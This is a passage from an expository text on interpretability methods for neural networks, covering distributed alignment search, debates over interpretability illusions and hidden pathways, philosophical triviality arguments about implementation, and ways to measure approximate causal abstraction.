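- Single neurons: each variable has its own neuron or group of neurons, and we search by trying out groups.
- Linear subspaces: each variable has its own set of directions, and one neuron can contribute to several variables. In the model of logical "and" that rotated its inputs by 20 degrees, each input had its own direction but not its own unit.
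- Arbitrary curved encodings: any invertible function may be needed to separate the variables. This covers the recurrent networks that stored information in a vector's length as well as its direction.

Each assumption allows everything the previous one allows, so matches further down the list are easier to find but are weaker evidence. Most current work assumes linear subspaces.

### Distributed alignment search

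Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to search for such subspaces by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. They call it distributed alignment search (DAS). It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a high-level variable, and the number k of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
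2. Start with some orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing lengths or angles. Multiplying the layer's activations by R gives new coordinates, and the first k of these stand for the variable.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input. Replace the first k new coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and finish the base run from there.
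4. Make the corresponding swap in the high-level description and record the output it predicts.
5. Adjust R so that the network's output moves closer to this prediction, and repeat with other pairs of inputs. The network's own weights never change.
6. Measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs that played no part in the training.

To locate several variables at once, we give each its own block of coordinates. If k is 1, the subspace is a single direction, which we can write as a vector v of length 1. The swap is then

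h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v,

where v·h is the amount of h that lies along v. Everything perpendicular to v keeps its value from the base input.

Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible, differentiable function could replace the rotation in principle, but it would be harder to implement efficiently. Training depends only on the network's output after a swap, so it does not check whether the network uses the chosen subspace the same way on ordinary inputs.

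### What the search found

To try the method on hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 16 or 32 ReLU units. Each object was a random vector, and the networks made no errors on objects they had never seen. The researchers then tested three descriptions, one with both comparisons (B1 and B2), one with B1 alone, and one whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object. In the first layer, the best IIA for each was:

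| Intermediate variables | DAS, 16 units | DAS, 32 units | Whole units closest to the DAS result | Best group of adjacent units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| B1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The networks therefore encoded the two comparisons, but not in separate units. In the 16-unit network, the score for both comparisons rose from 0.88 with the smallest subspace to 1.00 with the largest, so single directions did not fully capture the yes-or-no variables.

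The DAS scores come from the training pairs and are the best of three runs, so scores on new pairs could be lower. The last column is also doubtful because its scores, and those for the other two layers, are identical to the ones in the paper's table for a different experiment. At least one set is probably a copying error.

In the second layer, the score for both comparisons was at most 0.67, and in the third it was close to 0.5. The network may have combined the comparisons by then, or it may store them in a form that no rotation can separate, but the scores don't show which.

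A high score also doesn't show what the subspace contains. If it held only copies of the first two objects, swapping it would transfer their relation too, and the output would change as predicted. Geiger and colleagues therefore trained a second rotation inside the subspace for B1 to look for a part that encoded the first object. The score was about 0.5, which suggests that the network had reduced the pair to a comparison.

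The same check gave a different result for BERT, which Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned to judge entailment between sentences that differ in one word. They found a subspace of layer 9 that scored 1.00 for the relation between the two words, but a second rotation could split this subspace into the identities of the two words, with scores of up to 0.98. The subspace stored the two words, from which later layers could still compute the relation, rather than a variable for entailment.

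### Larger models

DAS leaves the choice of k to the researcher, who may have to repeat the search for many values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k during training, so the number of searches no longer grows with the width of the layer. It gives each rotated coordinate a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value the swap uses. The paper applied the method to a reasoning task about prices in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) report in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that IIA was around 85% even on inputs unlike the training data.

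A language model also has separate activations for each token (a word or part of a word), so researchers have to find the right token positions as well as the right directions. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) automated both tasks with a hypernetwork, a network whose output configures another procedure. Given a concept such as a person's year of birth, the hypernetwork picks the token positions and constructs the directions. Sun, Huang and colleagues report the best results so far for Llama3-8B on RAVEL, a benchmark for separating concepts in a model's activations. They acknowledge that a method this powerful could add new information to the model instead of finding what is already there, and they describe design choices meant to limit this.

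DAS can show where in a network a variable first appears. In one standard test, GPT-2 has to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone. The correct answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. A plausible algorithm for this task has a variable that records whether the repeated name came first or second at the start of the sentence. Wu and colleagues searched for a single direction that encodes this variable at the last token. IIA was about 11% at the input to layer 8 (counting from 0), 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, and 69% at the layer's output. No head scored above zero on its own, and two heads that earlier work had singled out scored less than 20% together. The score peaked only when the search covered nearly all of the heads.

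### A direction that works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping values along a direction can have exactly the predicted effect even though the network does not normally use that direction. Its smallest example takes a number x, computes three hidden units h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The output does not depend on h1. It would change if h2 changed, but h2 is 0 on every input, so only h3 carries x to the output.

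Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

| What we swap | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Neither h1 nor h2 has any effect when we swap it alone, but swapping along their sum changes the output completely. For a base x and a source x′, the hidden units become

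((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The difference between the inputs is visible in h1, and because the direction joins h1 to h2, the swap moves half of that difference into h2, where it affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call h1 causally disconnected and h2 dormant. DAS would give this direction a perfect score, just as it would h3.

They expected the same to happen in the MLP layers of transformers, which process each token separately. In GPT-2, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units, and a matrix maps their activations to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on the layer's output, and information in any of them can have the same role as h1.

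They tested this on the task with Mary and John. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, where later heads read it, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then removed from each direction the part that later computation ignores, and repeated the swap. For the residual stream, "later computation" meant the three attention heads that do most of the reading.

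| What they swapped | Preference for the correct name removed | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Entire MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

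The middle column gives the average drop in the model's preference for the correct name, so a value above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong one. Without the part that the next matrix maps to zero, the direction in the MLP lost most of its effect, whereas the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

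They got a similar result for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. They found directions in MLP layers that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but these stopped working without the ignored part. This result matters for the earlier claim that editing a location in GPT-2 shows where the model stores a fact. Other researchers had noticed that the edits also work in layers where the fact is apparently not stored. Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that, in a range of middle layers, the edits have almost the same effect as an intervention on a single direction. The edits can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway.

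### Illusion or discovery

Wu and colleagues, several of whom worked on DAS, accept that such directions are common but object to calling them illusions. They apply the removal test to h3, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful in the small example. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output also ignores part of h3. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, a swap along this vector keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject h3 too.

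However, this calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the formula for the swap requires, the swap has its full effect. Rescaling therefore removes Wu and colleagues' result, although they claim in a footnote that the result would get stronger. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its remaining vector points the same way, along (0, 2, 1). With only one output, the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones, so the example doesn't support either side.

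Their more general objection, which doesn't depend on this calculation, is that activations naturally vary in ways the next layer ignores, and a genuine encoding may extend into those dimensions. We can also describe the small network using the sum and difference of h1 and h2 as coordinates. The output is then x − x + x, in which two copies of the input normally cancel. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the first copy and leaves the other two unchanged, so the result is x′ − x + x = x′. On this reading, the direction carries a real copy of x. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in the small network.

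They think it is meaningful in a language model because MLP layers and attention heads seem to have different functions, and an explanation should follow the boundaries between them. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating parts of a network contains strong signals that happen to cancel. Directions with the right effect should exist in nearly all of these layers, whatever the layer does.

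The two sides also interpret the numbers differently. Wu and colleagues consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. They point out that an intervention that lowers the model's probability for the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference is significant. On the factual examples, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to reproduce the source's answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

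Both groups find the position of the repeated name encoded in the residual stream after layer 8, so they agree on where the variable is easiest to locate, but they disagree about whether a direction whose effect normally cancels out is part of the network's mechanism. Someone who only wants to control the output may not need to settle this. For claims about how the network normally works, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, which later computation at that token cannot bypass, and checking more than the final output.

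### Activations that no input produces

On ordinary inputs, the small network's hidden units always have the form (x, 0, x), so the swap's result, (3, 2, 1), is an off-distribution activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The same problem arises for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, because only such a box already contains every combination of its coordinate values.

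Grant and colleagues measured how far three methods move activations in language models away from natural ones. The methods were Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstruction, and mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of activations. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. For all three methods, the distance was larger than the baseline distance between natural activations.

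An intervention can produce a state far from those seen on ordinary inputs without being misleading. If the next layer doesn't use the unusual part of the state, or responds only to whether a value is positive, the rest of the run may be unaffected. The danger comes from what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs but affect the output after an intervention.

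In their example, a network with three ReLU units assigns an input to class A if any unit is active, and otherwise to class B. On ordinary inputs from class A, only the first or the second unit is ever active. They take two inputs from class B and add the average difference between the classes to each. The network now assigns both to class A, but one of them activates only the third unit, which no natural input activates. If we looked only at the outputs, we would conclude that the intervention had reproduced the normal mechanism in both cases.

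A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until something else changes. In a version of the example that adds a third class and an input for context, the altered state gives class A when the context is 0 and class C when it is 0.9, even though no ordinary input gives class C at 0.9. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far each intervention moves the activations, though nobody can test every context.

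They also propose adding a penalty during the search that pulls the swapped activations toward an average of natural ones. For each swap, we compute this average from inputs that already have the variable values the swap is supposed to produce. With a small penalty, Boundless DAS kept its IIA on the 7-billion-parameter model while the activations moved closer to natural ones. In a small artificial task, using only the penalty reduced the earth mover's distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 0.99 either way. The directions it found also worked better on classes left out of the search. But the penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful differences, and a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

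### Planting pathways to see whether the search uses them

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful swaps rely on a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The planted units are inactive on every prompt in the test set, so they don't change the models' answers. They become active only when an intervention pushes later activations beyond their usual range. The researchers could switch these units off and repeat a swap to see whether its success depended on them.

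DAS often used the planted pathways when it could. When these pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes in choosing "he" or "she" got more than half of their effect from them. In choosing "are" or "is", the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 and between 17% and 76% in the larger models. Liu and Chen suggest that the natural signal is stronger in the second task. A high IIA is therefore poor evidence about the normal mechanism if an easier route to the same output exists.

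On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying successful swaps that depended on a planted pathway, because these swaps tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. The planted pathways may let small changes in activations alter the decision, while the normal mechanism needs larger ones. The result is a problem for any correction that only keeps swapped activations close to natural ones.

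Liu and Chen looked further downstream instead. Their test repeats the run after the swap while holding later MLP units within the ranges they have on ordinary inputs that lead to the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on unusual activity. The test identified most of the planted cases when individual units left their normal range. It was much less reliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

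They also tried adding a penalty to DAS for unusual activity in later layers, but only on GPT-2. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its successes still relied mainly on the planted pathways.

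Experiments with planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. In the same models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps relied heavily on units outside their normal range. Even when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main direction of variation in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, it succeeded 2,232 times without any sign of such reliance. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that genuine signals can extend over many directions. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the restricted search's successes on the "are" or "is" task showed such signs. But the check mainly detects single units leaving their normal range. It caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases of this kind, and at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was unusual.

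## Ruling out mappings that would fit anything

DAS searches only over rotations of the activations, but it can still find directions that a network doesn't normally use. If we allow any invertible change of coordinates, we can match almost any algorithm to a network, so a match is very weak evidence about how the network works. Philosophers had the same problem when they asked what makes a physical object carry out a computation.

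### Rocks, walls and word processors

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument in detail. An automaton of this kind has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state. Suppose one alternates between states A and B, and we watch a rock for seven minutes. Radiation from the rock's surroundings keeps changing it, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we call every state from the odd-numbered minutes "A" and every state from the even-numbered minutes "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does. We could do the same for any other automaton that takes no input.

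Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture published in 1990. He argued that some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules has the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor, so by the textbook definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. Newman had raised the underlying worry in 1928, as Wiggershaus recounts in *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*. He pointed out that any collection with enough objects has whatever structure we like if we can choose which relations between the objects count.

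Chalmers objects that Putnam matched only a single run, whereas an automaton's rule also covers runs that did not happen. If a truck had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that Putnam's mapping does not cover. And if the automaton has a third state that this run never reaches, nothing in the rock corresponds to it. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "the states of the odd-numbered minutes" is not a natural physical state, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would rule out Putnam's mapping.

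Chalmers then shows that an object can easily meet this requirement. Suppose it contains a clock, which steps through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays in whatever position someone sets. We label the clock's states in dial position 1 with one run of the automaton, those in position 2 with a run that starts from a state we have not yet covered, and so on until every state is covered. The object would then make the right transitions whichever labeled state it started in. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

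Automata with inputs are harder to fit, because the rule must also hold for inputs that the object never received. But an object still fits if it gives the right outputs, has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. Each sequence of inputs then leaves it in a different state, which we can label with the state the automaton would have reached. In Chalmers's example, a machine that outputs 0 for every number is given a dial and a record of its inputs. It then counts as a machine that tests whether each number is prime and outputs 0 regardless of the result. Similarly, a lookup table for the equality task would count as carrying out the obvious algorithm if it kept a list of the objects it had seen, because we could work out B1 and B2 from the list.

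Chalmers's solution is to require structure inside the states. In a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components, and each component has a rule that determines its next value from the previous state and the inputs. To implement the automaton, an object must have a separate physical region for each component, and the regions must follow the rules for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. Very few objects can implement a complicated automaton. Constructive abstraction similarly requires a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable, and agreement between the two levels under interventions.

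This didn't end the debate. Searle had already granted that a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he thought the deeper problem was that nothing is a symbol until an observer treats it as one. Shagrir argues that even under stricter definitions, one system can implement several complex automata at once, and so might have several minds. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejected the appeal to runs that did not happen. His objection has some force for consciousness, since it seems odd that a mechanism that never operates could affect what someone experiences. It has much less force for interpretability, because an engineer who edits a network has reason to care how the edited network will run, even if it has never run that way before.

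### Any algorithm for any network that solves the task

Chalmers's condition is demanding because each component needs a physical region of its own. In a trained network, variables rarely have units to themselves, so abstraction under translation lets us change coordinates before we divide them into groups. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what follows if we may use any invertible map for this. Their main theorem rests on five assumptions:

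- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them. Texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer, without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
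- The network answers every input correctly.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, as long as we intervene only with values that actual inputs can produce. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider this a stronger triviality argument than the philosophers' original arguments, because it holds even under the causal and counterfactual conditions that were supposed to block those arguments.

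The idea of the proof is easiest to see for the equality task with inputs of 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has a different activation vector for each of the 16 inputs, and we want to fit the wrong circuit, the one that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4. We number the inputs from 1 to 16 and build the map as follows:

1. Choose new coordinates in which the activations for input *n* have the value *n* in every coordinate.
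2. Assign one coordinate to each comparison and leave the others spare. To read the first comparison off its coordinate, look up the input with that number and compare its A1 with its A3.
3. List the vectors that swaps can produce. An example is (3, 7, 12), which takes the first comparison from input 3, the second from input 7 and everything else from input 12. No input produces this vector, so we can still decide which activations it stands for.
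4. Work out the wrong circuit's answer after the same swap. Let the vector stand for some unused activations from which the network goes on to output that answer.

There are 16³ = 4,096 such combinations. Sixteen are ordinary runs, which the network already gets right, and we settle the other 4,080 in step 4. We never run out of unused activations, because infinitely many vectors lead to each answer. For an algorithm with several stages, Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to preserve the earlier values.

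The map in effect contains a table of 4,080 answers. It resembles the map that runs a computation to its end, except that each variable has its own coordinate and every swap has the predicted effect. It also resembles Chalmers's record of inputs. No two inputs produce the same activations, so each layer in effect records the input, and step 1 copies that record into every coordinate.

The construction fails if a layer discards information. In the hand-built equality network, the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both produce all zeros in the first hidden layer. The wrong circuit's first comparison is 1 for one of them and 0 for the other, so it predicts opposite answers when we use them as sources. But the network must give the same answer for both, whatever coordinates we choose, so no map at this layer can make the wrong circuit fit.

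Trained networks don't usually have this protection. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations in the networks they trained for the equality task. They also prove that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has no such pair if its numbers have unlimited precision. Their third assumption is less secure because some language models have words they can never output, though this seems to be rare in practice.

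The theorem shows only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues call building it a form of extreme overfitting, because it takes complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm. They don't claim that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned one would work on new inputs. The result also doesn't hold if we allow only linear maps.

### What flexible maps fitted in practice

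To test whether training could find such maps, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible residual network, whose input can be recovered exactly from its output. Deeper or wider networks of this kind are more flexible. They compared these networks with ordinary rotations and with groups of the original units, built up one unit at a time.

They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiments by Geiger and colleagues, using a network with three layers of 16 units. Rotations again gave much lower scores for the two comparisons in the third layer than in the first two. When a ten-layer reversible network replaced the rotations, the scores were close to perfect in all three layers. The earlier finding that the comparisons are easiest to locate in the first layer therefore depends on looking only for linear encodings.

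This result alone could mean that the third layer encodes the comparisons non-linearly, but the most flexible map also reached over 80% IIA in the first layer of a network with random weights. That network had learned nothing about comparing objects, so the map itself must account for whatever part of the score exceeds chance. Simpler maps gradually caught up during training.

One description did not fit under any kind of map. Its only variable copies the first object, and its score stayed at about 50%. The layers do seem to contain the object's identity, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small to use it.

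They also tested language models on the earlier task with Mary and John, in which one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm's one intermediate variable again records whether the giver was mentioned first or second. The models had 31 million to 410 million parameters and came from Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Only those with 160 million or more parameters learned the task. Yet a flexible map gave a perfect match in the middle layer of every untrained model.

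After training, the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters still couldn't do the task, and they matched the algorithm less well than they had with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training these models' activations bunch together along a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map matched the model almost perfectly at every stage of training. A four-layer map's score dipped at step 1,000, when the model may have been predicting words mainly from their overall frequency. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only as training advanced. The scores for rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end.

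The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so none of the results for untrained models follow from it. Under the definition, the algorithm can't be an abstraction of a network that fails the task, because the two already disagree without any intervention. Untrained models can still get perfect scores because the swaps combine different inputs, and the map can send the mixture to activations that happen to produce the predicted answer.

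If IIA is well above the network's unaided accuracy, the map may therefore be doing the task itself. Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw this even with rotations.

In the main experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained and scored the map on the same kind of pairs. When they trained it on sentences with one set of names and scored it on sentences with another, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned how to steer the model among particular names, but not how to change who gives and who receives in general.

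### Control without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition of implementation. They consider ruling out contrived maps in advance, for example by allowing only a narrower class of maps, insisting on natural states, or requiring an independent account of what each state represents. But they start from the view that a causal explanation should show how to change an outcome and what would happen if things were different. On that view alone, they find nothing wrong with a contrived map, because it gives the same complete control over each variable as any other abstraction under translation.

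They even suggest reading the proof constructively, as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any suitable algorithm. They compare it to results such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People often present those results as showing what successful behaviour requires, but the results also place no restriction on how the model corresponds to the regulator's internal states.

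This control is real, but in the 16-input example the description adds nothing to it. We could carry out step 4 only because we already knew the wrong circuit's answer to every swap and which activations make the network output that answer. Anyone who knows both can get the answer by setting the activations directly, without mentioning comparisons.

Geiger, Harding and Icard deal with such cases by separating implementation from good explanation. They think we could hardly ask for more than a causal map if we cared only about one exactly specified behaviour of one network at one time. But we almost always observe only a small sample of what a system does and want to know about the rest. We may also want to predict the effects of further training, and most tasks have no exact boundary. A good explanation should therefore predict new cases.

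For that purpose, it matters how the network carries out the algorithm. The map has to give the right value of B1 or B2 for new objects in the equality task without being adjusted. That is plausible if the map picks out something the network uses to compare objects, but very unlikely if it depends on a table of swaps. Geiger, Harding and Icard see this as a partial reason to prefer linear maps, because later parts of a network can easily read a linear encoding. But they expect some networks to need more complicated shapes, and think the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks.

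They also argue that we need to understand how a system learns. Researchers tend to propose short, general algorithms, and there is evidence that people and neural networks both favour solutions with short descriptions. Some networks seem to start generalising as an algorithm replaces memorised answers in their hidden layers. If this is common, then for a network that generalises well, a simple algorithm is a better guess than a complicated one that fits the same swaps.

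They say, too broadly, that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the maps and that reversible networks could not even learn them. This is true of the description that copies the first object, but reversible networks came close to 100% on the two comparisons and the sentences about giving. We therefore can't rely on contrived maps being too hard to find.

The test with unseen names supports their position better. The map gave good control over sentences with familiar names but poor control over those with unfamiliar ones, so by their criterion it explained little. As evidence that a good map can do more, they cite work by Huang and colleagues that used only linear maps to study questions with prices in a new currency. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used, and knowing where the variables were helped identify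 those cases. This is more convincing than a high IIA because it concerns answers the model gives without any swap, which the map cannot influence.

The two groups disagree less than they first appear to. Sutter and colleagues also think generalisation should play a crucial role, and Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that causal abstraction under an unrestricted map doesn't amount to understanding. They differ mainly over whether a contrived match should be called an "implementation". A researcher can avoid that dispute by stating which maps the search allowed and the new inputs on which the description has predicted the system's behaviour.

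### Checking a proposed map

One easy control is to repeat the search on a network with the same architecture and random weights, using the same kind of map, the same pairs of inputs and the same amount of training. The resulting score doesn't depend on anything the network has learned. If an untrained equality network scores 80%, a score of 85% for a trained one is little evidence that it implements the algorithm. Searches with rotations need this control too, since several studies have found scores above chance in random networks.

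The random network's score is not a strict threshold, because training can also make a match harder to find, as it did in the two smallest Pythia models. A related control keeps the trained network but gives the inputs arbitrary labels in place of the real variable. If the map can fit those labels, it could have memorised the real variable as well. Hewitt and Liang used this control to test how much a probe could memorise, and Arora and co-workers later applied it to causal abstraction.

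#### Inputs of a new kind

A held-out set containing only new combinations of familiar names would have missed the failure that Sutter and colleagues found. Test inputs should therefore differ from the training inputs in some way the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as new names, objects or wording.

If the swaps fail on these inputs, we should check whether the network answers them correctly without any swaps. If it doesn't, the algorithm doesn't describe the network on these inputs, although it could still describe it on the original ones. If the answers are correct, either the map overfitted its training data or the network handles the new inputs differently. We can then train a second map on the new inputs alone. If an equally simple map works there but uses different directions, the network may encode the variable differently for the two kinds of input.

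#### Accuracy against complexity

We can report IIA for a range of maps instead of choosing one class before the search. The range can include single units, rotations with an increasing number of dimensions, and non-linear maps with an increasing number of layers, all tested on both the trained network and a random one. For the largest Pythia model, IIA reaches 100% both before and after training if the map is flexible enough, but a one-layer map is enough for the trained model, while the untrained model requires a deeper one. The evidence about what the network has learned is therefore the difference in IIA between the two models when the maps are simple.

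Linear maps also vary in complexity. Choosing one direction in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream requires fixing 767 numbers. Choosing a 384-dimensional subspace requires fixing 384 × 384 = 147,456, and with that much freedom a search can fit a small set of pairs by accident. A report that describes the class of maps only as "linear" leaves out this difference.

Nobody has found a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Researchers faced the same question with probes and, according to Sutter and colleagues, proposed several answers without settling it, including plotting the trade-off and preferring the probe that gives the shortest description of the data. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour linear encodings in Pythia because the scores for rotations follow the model's accuracy, but they admit that they can't justify this formally. They also point out that using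 these tests to find out how networks encode variables is circular, because choosing which maps to allow already assumes an answer.

#### Rival algorithms

Even if we restrict the maps, more than one description may still fit. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different subspaces of it.

Some of these cases are harmless. A description of the equality network that includes only B1, and computes the answer from B1, A3 and A4, makes the same predictions about swaps of B1 as the full algorithm. Both descriptions are true, but the full algorithm is more detailed. We have to swap B2 as well to support the extra detail.

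The obvious algorithm and the wrong pairing make conflicting claims about which objects the network compares. Suppose a map for B1 scores 1 on all 256 pairs of inputs. We can keep this map and check the same swaps against the wrong pairing, which predicts a different answer on 128 of the pairs and so scores 1/2. This rules out the wrong pairing only for these coordinates. It may fit with others, so we also have to search separately for a map that fits it, using the same class of maps and the same amount of training.

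If both algorithms then score close to 1, the swaps have not distinguished them, and we need inputs on which they give different answers, such as two squares followed by a circle and a triangle. If the network accepts such inputs, we can run it on them without a map.

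## Reporting partial agreement and where it holds

On a trained network, even a good description usually has an IIA below 1. An IIA of 0.9 could mean that the description fails occasionally on every kind of input, or that it is completely wrong about a tenth of the inputs. It could also come from a lucky sample. To report a partial match, we have to specify how we measured the disagreement, find out where it occurs and allow for sampling error.

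### From an equation to a distance

An exact transformation requires the translated result of a low-level intervention to equal the high-level model's own result. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) requires only that the two results be close. We choose a distance between high-level states and compute it between the two results for every input and every allowed intervention. If the largest distance is at most α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction. Setting α to 0 gives the exact definition.

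They think high-level models in science are generally approximate in this way. Their running example is a model of El Niño that Chalupka and colleagues learned from data in 2016. It replaces detailed maps of wind speed and sea temperature over the Pacific with two variables that each take only a few values. Its predictions about how wind affects temperature are informative but not exact.

The distance depends on what we care about. If one researcher ignores errors about people's height and another ignores errors about their gender, the same model can be accurate for one and poor for the other. IIA uses a distance of 0 if the outputs agree and 1 if they don't, so it counts a small error the same as a large one.

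Taking the largest distance lets one unusual case determine the score. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern therefore also define versions that use probabilities. We can average the distance over inputs and report the result for the worst intervention. If only serious errors matter, we can report how likely the distance is to exceed some limit. We can also average over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention. For example, a room could reach an average of 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest frozen, but a heater with a fan will hardly ever produce that state, so that state should have very little effect on the average distance.

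Geiger and colleagues combine the results over a probability distribution of interventions, for example by averaging, as IIA does. In one of their examples, the high-level model adds numbers after rounding each down to a multiple of ten. The sum of 17 and 25 is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. It is wrong by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The average error is therefore 4.5, although no single sum is ever wrong by 4.5. (The published formula takes remainders instead of rounding, which gives the same average.)

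### One description with four scores

The hand-built equality network shows how far these measures can differ. H1 and H2 encode B1, and the network gives a wrong answer if both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other. Suppose that each pair independently matches half the time, differs by 1 in 49% of cases, and differs by only 0.001 in the remaining 1%. We take H1 and H2 from a random source input and compare the network's answer with the algorithm's:

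| First pair of the source | Share of swaps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 50% | 100% |
| Differs by 1 | 49% | 99% |
| Differs by 0.001 | 1% | 51% |
| All swaps | 100% | 99% |

If the source differs by 0.001, the network fails whenever the second pair of the base input differs by 1, which is 49% of the time. Combining the same errors in four ways gives very different results:

| How we combine the errors | Error |
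|---|---|
| Average over all swaps | 0.01 |
| Average for the worst high-level intervention (setting B1 to 0) | 0.02 |
| Average for the worst low-level intervention (a difference of 0.001) | 0.49 |
| Largest error in any single case | 1 |

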